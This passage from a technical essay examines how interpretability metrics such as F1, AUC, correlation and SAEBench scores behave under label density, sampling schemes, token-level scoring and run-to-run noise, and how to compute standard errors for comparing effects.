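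After each metric is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the change in score is Δs = s(a, c′) − s(a, c). A metric detects the damage to a neuron's labels if Δs is below −0.001, and its result is the share of neurons where it detects the damage. To pass, its result must be above 90% on both tests, with real neurons and with ideal ones.

The real units come from eight settings in vision and language models, including the output neurons of image classifiers and of GPT-2. The ideal neurons are simulated and activate on exactly the inputs that contain the concept. Their densities range from 0.01% to 49.9%.

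Most of the 18 metrics are familiar by now. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision as the cut-off falls. Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the means, and Spearman correlation uses ranks instead of values. The mean activation difference compares mean activation on inputs with and without the concept. Weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI) gives higher scores to descriptions that fit the active inputs and lower scores to common concepts. The figures are the percentages of neurons on which each metric detected the damage.

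| Metric | Missing, real | Missing, ideal | Extra, real | Extra, ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cosine similarity | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| AUPRC | 96 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| F1 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Jaccard overlap | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99 | 100 | 96 | 89.5 |
| WPMI | 96 | 100 | 59 | 100 |
| Recall | 99 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99 | 100 | 54 | 60 |
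| AUC | 95 | 100 | 59 | 60 |
| Correlation (top-and-random) | 88 | 100 | 60 | 44 |
| Precision | 46 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64 | 60 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Inverse AUC | 53 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Mean activation difference | 60 | 60 | 99 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 24 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Spearman correlation | 64 | 67 | 49 | 44 |
| Spearman (top-and-random) | 80 | 100 | 60 | 20 |

Only the first five pass. Oikarinen and colleagues call WPMI and inverse AUPRC borderline. Even the metrics that pass do worse than their averages in some settings. On the output neurons of a scene classifier, F1 detected missing labels in only 57% of cases and AUPRC in 84%.

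### Why rare concepts cause most of the failures

Consider an ideal neuron with density γ and a description twice as broad as it should be. A share γ of the inputs is correctly labelled positive, another share γ is wrongly labelled positive, and the remaining 1 − 2γ is correctly labelled negative. Then

- accuracy = 1 − γ;
- AUC = 1 − γ/(2(1 − γ));
- F1 = 2γ/(2γ + γ) = 2/3;
- correlation = √((1 − 2γ)/(2(1 − γ))).

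| Density | Accuracy | AUC | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Half of the description's positive labels are wrong in every row. Accuracy and AUC still approach 1 as density falls, because both scores rise with the number of inputs where the concept is absent and the neuron is inactive. AUC falls more in the simulation by Oikarinen and colleagues than in this formula, by 0.084 at 10% density and 0.008 at 1%, but the falls shrink with density in the same way. Density has the same effect with real neurons. In a dataset of bird photographs where each concept appears in at least 5% of images, AUC detected the extra labels for every concept neuron. It detected them for 30% of the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier.

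The cut-off of 0.001 makes these failures look more complete than they are. At a density of 0.1%, AUC should fall by only 0.0005, which is less than the cut-off, so it fails the test by construction. When Oikarinen and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 0.0001 for the ImageNet neurons, balanced accuracy detected the extra labels in 99.8% of cases instead of 23%, and AUC in 85% instead of 29%. These metrics usually rank the right description above the broad one, but by a margin that measurement noise can easily hide. Oikarinen and colleagues reply that accuracy fails at a low enough density, whatever the cut-off.

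They also ran a comparison that needs no such cut-off. For ten sets of units with known concepts, they scored every pairing of a unit with a description and checked whether the correct pairings scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is near 0, correlation averaged 0.88, AUPRC 0.84, F1 0.81, AUC 0.77 and Spearman correlation 0.09. Precision got 0.80, almost as much as F1, despite failing the missing-labels test. A metric's bias towards specific descriptions has little effect on this result if few of the wrong descriptions are too specific. Cosine similarity got 0.87, but in one setting it fell from 0.90 to 0.04 when they added 1 to every activation, which does not change what a neuron responds to. Most of these units were output neurons, so the ranking of metrics may differ for neurons deeper inside a model.

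Both versions of AUC are still in use. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) assigns each feature of an unsupervised SAE the concept with the highest inverse AUC. If pets make up 1% of inputs, half of them are dogs, and a feature is active on exactly the pets, then "pet" scores 1 and "dog" scores 0.9975, so a little noise could reverse the choice. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) generates images from a neuron's description and measures how well the neuron's activation separates them from random images. Some random images may also contain the concept, so the labels are incomplete. Oikarinen and colleagues note that inverse AUC suits such labels because missing ones hardly affect it, but this also means it can't reveal that a description is too narrow. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* also reports a correlation, which helps.

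### Sampling half the inputs from the top

Labelling every input is expensive, so several well-known evaluations of language-model units use top-and-random sampling, which takes half the sample from the highest activations and half at random. Correlation passes both tests on uniformly sampled data but fails the extra-labels test on top-and-random samples.

Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 at random. If the neuron is ideal and its density is 1%, all 25 top inputs contain the concept under either description, so only the random inputs can show that a description is too broad. At density γ, the chance that at least one random input has an extra label is 1 − (1 − γ)²⁵, which is 93% at a density of 10% and 22% at 1%. In their simulation, the extra labels lowered the score in 92.8% of runs at 10% density and 22.6% at 1%. They think this explains why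 Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that descriptions with very high top-and-random correlations could have fairly low F1 scores.

The usual correction is to weight each input by p/q, where p is its probability under uniform sampling and q is its actual probability of selection. If 25 inputs come from the top 0.2% and 25 from the other 99.8%, each input in the second group should count 499 times as much as one in the first. Weighting removes the bias, but the 25 inputs in the second group will still usually include none that the broad description gets wrong.

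Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) therefore later changed both which inputs they drew and how they weighted them, in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. They used SigLIP, a model that matches images to text, to guess which images contain the concept. They then sampled each image roughly in proportion to |activation × guess|, after standardising both values. If the neuron and the concept each have a density of 1%, this product is about 99 when both are present, 1 when only one is, and 0.01 when neither is. An image that contains the concept but doesn't activate the neuron is about 100 times as likely to be selected as an image with neither. With the p/q weights, the method achieved a similar error to uniform sampling with about a thirtieth of the labels.

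Low density also magnifies labelling mistakes. The raters in that study were wrong 13% of the time. If 50 of 50,000 images showed a lizard, raters with this error rate would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. To reduce the effect of such errors, the study combined the ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present. It then compared five ways of writing descriptions, by correlation over the whole range of activations. The best averaged 0.195, and two that rely on large language models averaged 0.120 and 0.125. The researchers suggest that the language models see only highly activating images and write descriptions that are too specific, a fault that an evaluation using only the highest activations can easily miss.

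### The same neuron on two datasets

The missing-labels and extra-labels tests compare descriptions on one dataset, so a metric can pass both and still mislead a researcher who compares datasets. Suppose a neuron is active on 80% of the inputs that contain a concept (its hit rate) and on 1% of those that don't (its false-alarm rate), and only the label density changes between datasets. Precision, recall and AUC now have their usual meanings, with the neuron predicting the label.

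| Label density | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| F1 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Correlation | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| AUC (active or inactive) | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.895 |

A neuron can have an F1 of 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.14 on another, even though it behaves identically on both, because the concept is rarer in the second. If the neuron fires on 80% of inputs that contain the concept and 1% of those that don't, then among 10,000 inputs it produces 800 hits and 90 false alarms at a density of 10%, but 8 hits and about 100 false alarms at 0.1%. A paper that reports these scores might wrongly conclude that the neuron represents the concept only in the first domain.

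AUC avoids this problem because it compares positives with negatives regardless of how many there are of each. But it barely changes in response to differences that matter when a concept is rare. If a second neuron has the same hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, its AUC is 0.8995 instead of 0.895, while its F1 at a label density of 0.1% is 0.57 instead of 0.14. AUC or the two rates are the right measures for checking whether a neuron responds differently to the concept in two domains, but using the neuron as an alarm requires knowing its precision or F1 at the density where it will operate.

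The null baseline also changes with label density. A unit that is always active has an F1 of 2π/(1 + π) at label density π, which is 0.67 on a balanced benchmark and 0.002 at a density of 0.1%. An F1 of 0.60 is therefore below this baseline on the first benchmark and far above it on the second. The guidelines *Metrics reloaded* (2022) make a similar point about average precision, which summarizes the precision-recall curve and equals the label density for a random classifier. In their simulated example with a rare class, AUC is 0.95 and average precision is 0.32.

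*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes some researchers' conclusion that AUPRC is generally better for rare classes. It shows that AUPRC can favour improvements in subgroups where positives are more common, so a method could raise its score by improving on the easy part of a mixed benchmark. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that AUROC and AUPRC always rank two classifiers the same way if one classifier's curve lies above the other's throughout. When the curves cross, AUPRC favours the classifier that does better at low false-alarm rates. The same paper warns that the estimated precision-recall curve is imprecise for small samples with few positives.

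### Matching densities and reporting both rates

One remedy is to compute F1 at the same label density for both datasets. With hit rate h, false-alarm rate f and a chosen density π,

F1 = 2hπ / (hπ + f(1 − π) + π).

A researcher can also subsample one dataset until the densities match, but this discards data. Reporting h and f at a stated cut-off is more useful, because a reader can then calculate F1 for any density. This calculation assumes that the inputs without the concept are similar in both benchmarks. If one benchmark contains near misses, such as the river sense of "bank" for a concept about finance, its false-alarm rate will be higher, and reweighting will not remove the difference.

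A balanced benchmark may also have too few negatives to estimate the false-alarm rate f. With 200 negatives, a neuron whose true false-alarm rate is 1% has a 13% chance of producing no false alarms. The formula would then give an F1 of 0.89 at a density of 0.1%, when the real value is 0.14.

Measuring low-density performance directly is better, and *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) does this for 500 concepts. The benchmark compares methods for detecting concepts in a language model's activations and for steering its output. It reports F1 on a balanced test set and again after adding 3,600 negative examples per concept, which reduced the share of positives to about 1%. The order of the methods changed little, although PCA and LAT, which look for a main direction of variation, got much worse. SAEs did poorly in both settings, which counts against the idea that their sparsity would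 help with rare concepts. Wu and colleagues chose cut-offs that maximised F1. Choosing them separately for each density would reduce the drop in F1, because a rarer concept calls for a stricter cut-off.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) varied density in the training data instead, from 5% to 95% positive. The study trained classifiers on activations, with and without SAE features among the options, and found that including them did not improve performance on average. Agreement across 19 ratios makes this finding more credible than a test at one ratio would, but many of the concepts that SAE features are said to represent are much rarer than 5%.

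Hit rates can also be measured on their own. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) gives a language model texts that activate a feature, asks it for similar texts and counts how many of those activate the feature. The result doesn't depend on label density because every generated text is meant to be a positive. It also doesn't depend on a written description, which could be wrong. But a feature that is active on everything would get a perfect score, so the hit rate needs to be reported with a false-alarm rate.

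### Tokens and whole texts

Researchers also choose whether to score a feature on each token or on whether it is active anywhere in a text. Suppose a feature has a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, and a single active token marks the whole text as positive. If errors are independent, the false-alarm rate for a text of L tokens is 1 − 0.99^L, which is 27.5% for 32 tokens, 72% for 128 and 99% for 512. The same feature looks fairly selective on a benchmark of short texts and useless on one of long texts. Real errors tend to cluster, which makes the increase smaller, but longer texts still offer more chances for an error.

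Scoring texts instead of tokens also changes label density, and can raise some metrics while lowering others. Suppose every text has 100 tokens and a tenth of the texts contain the concept, each in exactly one token. Label density is then 0.1% by token and 10% by text. As before, the neuron has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1% per token.

| | By token | By text |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 93% |
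| False-alarm rate | 1% | 63% |
| F1 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.895 | 0.65 |

F1 rises and balanced accuracy falls. The higher hit rate is also misleading, because some texts count as hits only due to a false alarm on another token.

Taking the mean over tokens instead of the maximum reduces the effect of length but introduces a different bias. The mean favours concepts that run through a whole text, such as its language or tone, while the maximum favours those that appear in a single word. For example, a text with an activation of 10 on one of its 100 tokens and 0 on the rest has a maximum of 10 and a mean of 0.1. A text with an activation of 1 on every token has a maximum and a mean of 1. The two rules rank these texts in opposite orders, so the choice affects even AUC, which depends only on ranking.

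Wu and colleagues describe both rules, the highest token score in their account of the method and the mean in their account of the results. The discrepancy matters most for SAEs, because for the SAE variant with access to labels, they used maximum activations to pick the best feature for each concept. That variant's average AUC was 0.917, against 0.695 for the ordinary SAE. Anyone repeating the comparison would need to know which rule produced those figures.

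If the concept has token-level labels, scoring each token separately keeps longer texts from producing more false alarms just because they have more tokens. If only whole texts have labels, researchers can cut the texts to a common length or set the threshold for each length so that the false-alarm rate per text stays the same. A rate of 1% per text requires a rate per token of about 0.03% for 32-token texts and 0.002% for 512-token texts.

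### Pass/fail and graded scores

Exact-match scoring has the reverse problem because one wrong token fails the whole answer. If a model gets each token right with probability p and errors are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. An ablation that lowers p from 0.98 to 0.95 would then lower the expected exact-match score from 0.98^L to 0.95^L.

| Answer length | Before | After | Fall |
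|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
| 5 tokens | 90% | 77% | 13 points |
| 20 tokens | 67% | 36% | 31 points |

The ablated neurons seem ten times as important for the longest answers as for the shortest, even though the damage per token is the same. Graded scores, such as the average log-probability of the correct tokens, don't compound the per-token damage over the length of the answer.

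The best-known argument about such effects concerns "emergent abilities", which small models appear to lack and larger ones suddenly have. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the metric. They replotted published results with graded metrics and found mostly smooth curves, although according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they accepted that some jumps could be real. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest version of the argument. Suppose a model of scale s has an underlying score z = a log s + b, and the benchmark reports a pass if z exceeds a threshold τ. The reported ability then jumps from 0 to 1 at one scale, even though z rises smoothly.

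Later work supports that concession. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' scores on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and C-Eval, during training. It used accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three began to improve only after the pre-training loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed in their random seed. On addition problems longer than those seen in training, the models fell into distinct clusters, both under exact match and under a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* also reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output change abruptly at the same point in training.

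Statistical criteria for a jump have their own thresholds. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Their emergence score of 8.5 is too low to count as emergent under the criterion Schaeffer and colleagues used, although most readers would call the last step a jump.

Some textbook accounts, such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still present the smooth curves as the main reply to claims of sudden ability, although evidence since 2023 suggests that pass/fail scoring can create some jumps but doesn't account for all of them. A graded metric isn't automatically the right one either. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the choice of metric also depends on what counts as mastering the task. A model that answers 4,311 instead of 4,312 gets three of four digits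 right but still gets the sum wrong. If an ablation lowers exact-match accuracy on only one of two benchmarks, checking the log-probability per token on both can show whether answer length explains the difference.

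## How large must a difference be before a benchmark can show it?

Two results with the same metric, scale and label density can still differ by chance, because many benchmarks sample texts or split data at random. To claim that one SAE beats another, a researcher needs to know how much the same SAE's score usually varies between runs.

SAEBench is the standard set of benchmarks for SAEs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 SAEs on eight metrics and required every metric to be "deterministic and reproducible". Fixing the random seed meets that requirement but doesn't make a score more precise, because a different seed would still give a different score. Chanin, a co-author of the paper, published an audit in May 2026 titled *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He repeated six metrics on an unchanged SAE, tracked them during SAE training, and compared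 three of them with the ground truth on synthetic data. His SAEBench co-authors don't appear to have published a reply.

### What the six metrics measure

- Sparse probing picks the k features whose mean activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as texts in French. It trains a classifier on those features and reports its accuracy on new texts. A high score for k = 1 means that a single feature captures the concept.
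- The sae-probes metric, a later addition to SAEBench, does the same with more concepts and tunes each classifier's L1 penalty by cross-validation.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example biographies in which all the doctors are men. It sets the N features most associated with gender to zero and measures how much of the accuracy gap to an unbiased classifier this closes.
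- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one classifier for each of several classes, such as four professions. It zeroes the N features that matter most to one classifier, then subtracts the average accuracy loss of the other classifiers from the loss of that one.
- Autointerp has a language model describe 1,000 randomly chosen features. A second model predicts from each description which texts activate the feature.
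- RAVEL edits features to change one fact about an entity and leave the rest alone, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The "cause" score measures the intended change, "isolation" measures how well the other facts survive, and "disentangle" is the mean of the two. (Chanin's appendix swaps the last two definitions, but his numbers fit this version.)

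### Five runs on one SAE

Chanin ran each metric five times, with different seeds, on a published SAE with about 65,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The SAE was the same in every run, so any spread in the scores is noise from the metric. He summarised this spread as the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | CV | Minimum reliable difference |
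|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.3% | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
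| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

The CV exaggerates the contrast between metrics because it depends on where a metric's zero point lies. TPP has a standard deviation of 0.010 at both N = 10 and N = 500, but its CV falls from 39% to 2.8% because the mean at N = 10 is only 0.025. For accuracies, the CV understates the noise, since even a useless SAE scores well above zero. In a smaller version of the benchmark, Chanin scored an SAE with random weights, tuned to be as sparse as the real one. It got 0.744 on sparse probing at k = 5, while the real SAE got 0.858 with a standard deviation of 0.004. The standard deviation is 0.5% of the real SAE's score but 3.5% of the gap between the two SAEs, which is close to the noise level of SCR.

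RAVEL's disentangle score, the mean of its cause and isolation scores, varies less from run to run than either of them. The isolation score has a standard deviation of 0.018. If its errors were independent of those in the cause score, the disentangle score would have a standard deviation of 0.013, but the actual figure is 0.001. A gain in one part must therefore almost exactly cancel a loss in the other, so a paper that reports only the cause score reports a noisier measure.

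### The minimum reliable difference

To derive the last column of the table, suppose a researcher scores two equally good SAEs once each, and single scores have a standard deviation of σ between seeds. The difference between the two scores then has a variance of σ² + σ² and a standard deviation of σ√2. If σ were known exactly, 95% of such differences would be smaller than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ.

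Five runs give only a rough estimate s of σ, so Chanin replaces 1.96 with the corresponding value of the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, 2.776. The threshold is

2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s.

For sae-probes at k = 5, s is 0.002 and the threshold is 0.008, so a lead of 0.005 is no evidence that one SAE is better. For TPP at N = 50, s is 0.021 and the threshold is 0.083. The mean score is 0.094, so one SAE would need to score nearly twice as high as the other to reach the threshold. Even a true difference equal to the threshold would go undetected about half the time, because noise lowers the observed gap as often as it raises it.

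Averaging several runs per SAE lowers the threshold. With S runs each, it is t × s × √(2/S), where t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. This gives 2.27s for three runs and 1.46s for five. Chanin's rounded figures of 1.6s and 1.0s omit the factor √2, so anyone who uses them will accept differences that are too small. The value of s also varies by up to a factor of two between the four SAEs he tested, which came from Gemma, GPT-2 and Llama models.

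The threshold accounts only for noise from rerunning the benchmark, not for randomness in training the SAE or the choice of concepts.

### Scores that fall during training

A measure of quality should improve as an SAE trains. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each. Two were BatchTopK SAEs, a common type, and two were Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first 2,048 and the first 8,192 features must also work as dictionaries on their own. He scored them at regular checkpoints and fitted a line to the scores recorded after the first 100 million tokens. Reconstruction error, autointerp, RAVEL disentangle and both kinds of sparse probing improved steadily.

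When N was 50 or more, TPP and SCR both fell in all four SAEs, TPP by 0.021 to 0.062 per billion tokens. At N = 10, TPP rose in all four, so Chanin's summary that TPP gets worse with training is true only for the larger values of N. SCR at N = 10 fell in the two BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. The faster rate implies a total fall of 0.09 over the remaining 1.4 billion tokens, about three times the minimum reliable difference.

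These declines show that more training can lower the score of an SAE that already works, which is a serious fault in a benchmark meant to guide training. Chanin overstates the result when he writes that the declines imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. His SAE with random weights scored about zero on both SCR and TPP at N = 10, far below the trained one on SCR.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

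Researchers usually change one setting and look for a small gain, and seldom compare SAEs as different as these four. Chanin therefore trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, with three seeds each, that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used, from one to four. He split the variance of every score into parts due to the variant, the training seed and fluctuation between checkpoints. In simulations with pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 20% less than once in a thousand trials, so he used 20% as the threshold for a reliable signal.

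Only 7 of 34 metrics passed. Four of them measure reconstruction or the share of features that are ever active, and the other three are sae-probes at k = 1, sae-probes at k = 5 and RAVEL disentangle. The variant accounted for 9% of the variance in SCR at N = 10 and 5% in sparse probing at k = 1. On nine metrics, including these two, a different variant won for each training seed. That is fewer than the roughly 13 of 34 expected by chance, since choosing at random among four variants for each of three seeds would give three different winners 38% of the time.

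A low share can mean that a metric is too noisy or that the variants hardly differ in what it measures. The test can't distinguish these explanations because nobody knows the true quality of these SAEs. Either way, someone who ran most of these benchmarks once on this set of SAEs would have learned very little about which variant to use.

The metrics' rankings also agree less when the SAEs are similar. Chanin ranked the SAEs by each metric and computed the rank correlation for every pair of metrics, leaving out the noisiest. The mean was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones. Among the similar SAEs, sparse probing at k = 1 and at k = 10 had a correlation of −0.4. A single value like this is weak evidence, because two random rankings of four items have a correlation of −0.4 or lower 37.5% of the time. The drop in the mean is better evidence, although many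 of the metrics are versions of one another and so are not independent.

Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable of the metrics beyond reconstruction, and credits its cross-validation and its 113 datasets, compared with 5 for the older sparse probing. The difference in size is smaller than those counts suggest. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains that SAEBench divides the five datasets into 35 yes-or-no tasks, while the 113 datasets are one task each. If every task contributed independent noise, going from 35 to 113 tasks would reduce the standard deviation by a factor of 1.8. It fell from 0.003 to 0.002 at k = 5, but from 0.009 to 0.001 at k = 1. Tasks from the same dataset probably share some of their noise, which would make the 35 tasks equivalent to fewer than 35 independent ones. The audit compares the two metrics only as wholes, so it doesn't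 separate the effect of the extra data from that of the cross-validation.

### Synthetic data with known features

A metric could be steady and good at separating SAEs yet measure something irrelevant. To check for this, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, a generator he wrote with Adrià Garriga-Alonso. It produces artificial activations by adding up the directions of features from a known list of 16,384, some of which can be active only when a broader "parent" feature is active. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 features each on these activations. He then matched each learned direction to a true one and used the mean cosine similarity of the matched pairs as the measure of the SAE's real quality.

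The table gives the rank correlation between this quality and each metric at three settings. Autointerp and RAVEL are missing because they need real language.

| Metric | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP (N = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
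| SCR (N = 10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

No TPP setting passes both this test and the training test. At N = 10, TPP rose during training but had no relation to true quality, and at N = 500 it tracked true quality but fell during training. At all three settings, it also correlated negatively with a second measure of quality, an F1 score for whether the learned features are active on the right inputs.

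SCR does better at N = 10, but even there, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true features. This may happen because SCR deletes a fixed number of features. If a perfect SAE represents a concept with one or two features, zeroing ten also removes eight or nine unrelated ones, and zeroing 500 does far more damage. This could also explain why SCR scores fall during training, if training gathers each concept into fewer features.

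On three altered versions of the generator, SCR's correlation with quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Chanin treats this range as a further failure, but each version had only five trained SAEs and one seed, and he acknowledges that sampling noise contributes to the range. The conclusions about training and similar SAEs also depend on a single language model, Gemma 2 2B.

Sparse probing also misses some differences between SAEs. For single features at k = 16, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. When Chanin shuffled the directions of a real SAE among its features, the sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp scores barely changed. These metrics use only the activations, so they can't detect that every feature has the wrong direction. The same shuffle reduced SCR and TPP at N = 10 to about zero, and RAVEL disentangle from 0.697 to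 0.290.

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. The case against TPP is strong, but the case against SCR depends on the setting. Karvonen and colleagues reported that Matryoshka SAEs beat other types by 30–40% on SCR and on a measure of feature absorption, focusing on N = 20. That lead would be about 0.08 for an SAE like the one in the reseeding test, where the minimum reliable difference at N = 20 is 0.03. Rerun noise is therefore unlikely to explain the lead, and SCR still correlated positively with true quality at N = 20. However, a higher SCR may still not mean a better SAE when the scores are already high.

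*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still report both metrics. The latter compares two ways of selecting training data. In one comparison, TPP at N = 20 is 0.248 for random selection and 0.210 for the alternative, a gap of 0.038. The audit's standard deviation for that setting is 0.016, which gives a threshold of 0.063 for single runs. The gap is well below that threshold, though the threshold is only a rough guide because it comes from a different SAE.

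### "It works on A but not on B"

A claim that compares two differences needs more than a threshold for one difference. Suppose a researcher ablates some neurons and accuracy falls by 6 points on benchmark A and by 3 points on benchmark B. Each estimate has a standard error of 2.5 points, meaning it would vary with a standard deviation of 2.5 points if the researcher repeated the experiment with new questions.

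| | Estimate | Standard error | Ratio | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall on A | 6 | 2.5 | 2.40 | 0.02 | 1.1 to 10.9 |
| Fall on B | 3 | 2.5 | 1.20 | 0.23 | −1.9 to 7.9 |
| A minus B | 3 | 3.5 | 0.85 | 0.40 | −3.9 to 9.9 |

These results do not show that the neurons matter for A but not for B, even though only the effect on A is significant at the usual 5% level. That claim is about the difference between the effects, which is 3 points with a standard error of √(2.5² + 2.5²) = 3.5. A difference this large would be unsurprising if the neurons mattered equally for both. The data also do not show that the neurons are irrelevant to B, because the interval for B includes 6, the effect measured on A.

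With these standard errors, the difference between the two effects would have to be at least 6.9 points to be significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, the researcher would need about eleven times as many questions on both benchmarks. Comparing the two intervals by eye can also lead the researcher to miss a significant difference. If the effects were 8 and 0 points, their intervals would overlap even though the difference would be significant.

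This mistake was common in neuroscience. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers, 2011) reviewed 513 articles on behavioural, systems and cognitive neuroscience in five leading journals. The mistake was possible in 157 of them. Of these, 78 tested the difference directly and 79 compared one significant effect with one non-significant effect. A further 120 articles on cellular and molecular neuroscience contained no correct test and at least 25 instances of the mistake. In about a third of the main review's error cases, the reviewers were convinced that the correct test would still have supported the claim, but they could not tell for the rest. The 2022 review *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* cites evidence that most articles claiming a difference between the sexes make the same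 mistake.

The structure of many interpretability claims also encourages it. For example, ablating Li and colleagues' "truth neurons" in Qwen lowered accuracy far more on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA. The claim that those neurons are specific to misconceptions depends on the 6.47-point difference between the two drops and on the standard error of that difference.

### Computing the standard error

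The right standard error depends on how the researcher collected the scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If the scores on n independent questions have variance v, the standard error of the mean is √(v/n). For pass/fail questions with accuracy p, this is √(p(1 − p)/n).

An ablation experiment asks the model the same questions twice, so the two accuracies aren't independent. Miller recommends computing the change on each question and taking the standard error of the mean change. Suppose that accuracy falls from 80% to 74% on 400 questions, with 32 answers going from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. Treating the two runs as independent gives a standard error of 3.0 points for the fall. The paired calculation gives 1.6, because most questions have the same result both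 times. Pairing also works when two methods or two SAEs are tested on the same questions, but it doesn't help compare the effects on A and B if those benchmarks have different questions.

Grouped questions have the opposite effect. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of them wrong. To account for this, Miller adds the products of deviations for each pair of questions in a group, which increases the standard error when their scores rise and fall together. On results from Anthropic's models, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which translates the same 250 questions into several languages.

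Interpretability datasets often have such groups, because researchers generate prompts from templates or score many tokens of one text. If each group has m scores and the correlation between scores within a group is r, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r). For 1,000 prompts split evenly among 20 templates, a correlation of only 0.1 gives a factor of 2.4. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this problem by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases.

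Sampling a model's answers at random also adds noise. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise, but not the noise from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, with pass/fail answers and evenly spread difficulty, four answers per question halve the variance compared with one, and further answers can bring the total reduction to at most two-thirds. Using the probability of the right answer instead of a sampled answer removes the answer noise without repeated sampling. Miller advises against making answers less random by lowering the sampling temperature, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between questions.

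The same formulas give the number of questions a benchmark needs. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1/3, detecting a true difference of 3 points with 80% probability takes about 970 independent questions. Under the same assumption, a study with 100 questions can detect a difference of 9 points, and one with 26 questions, the size of the smallest test set used by Vaddi and Vaddi, can detect a difference of 18 points.

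### What an error bar leaves out

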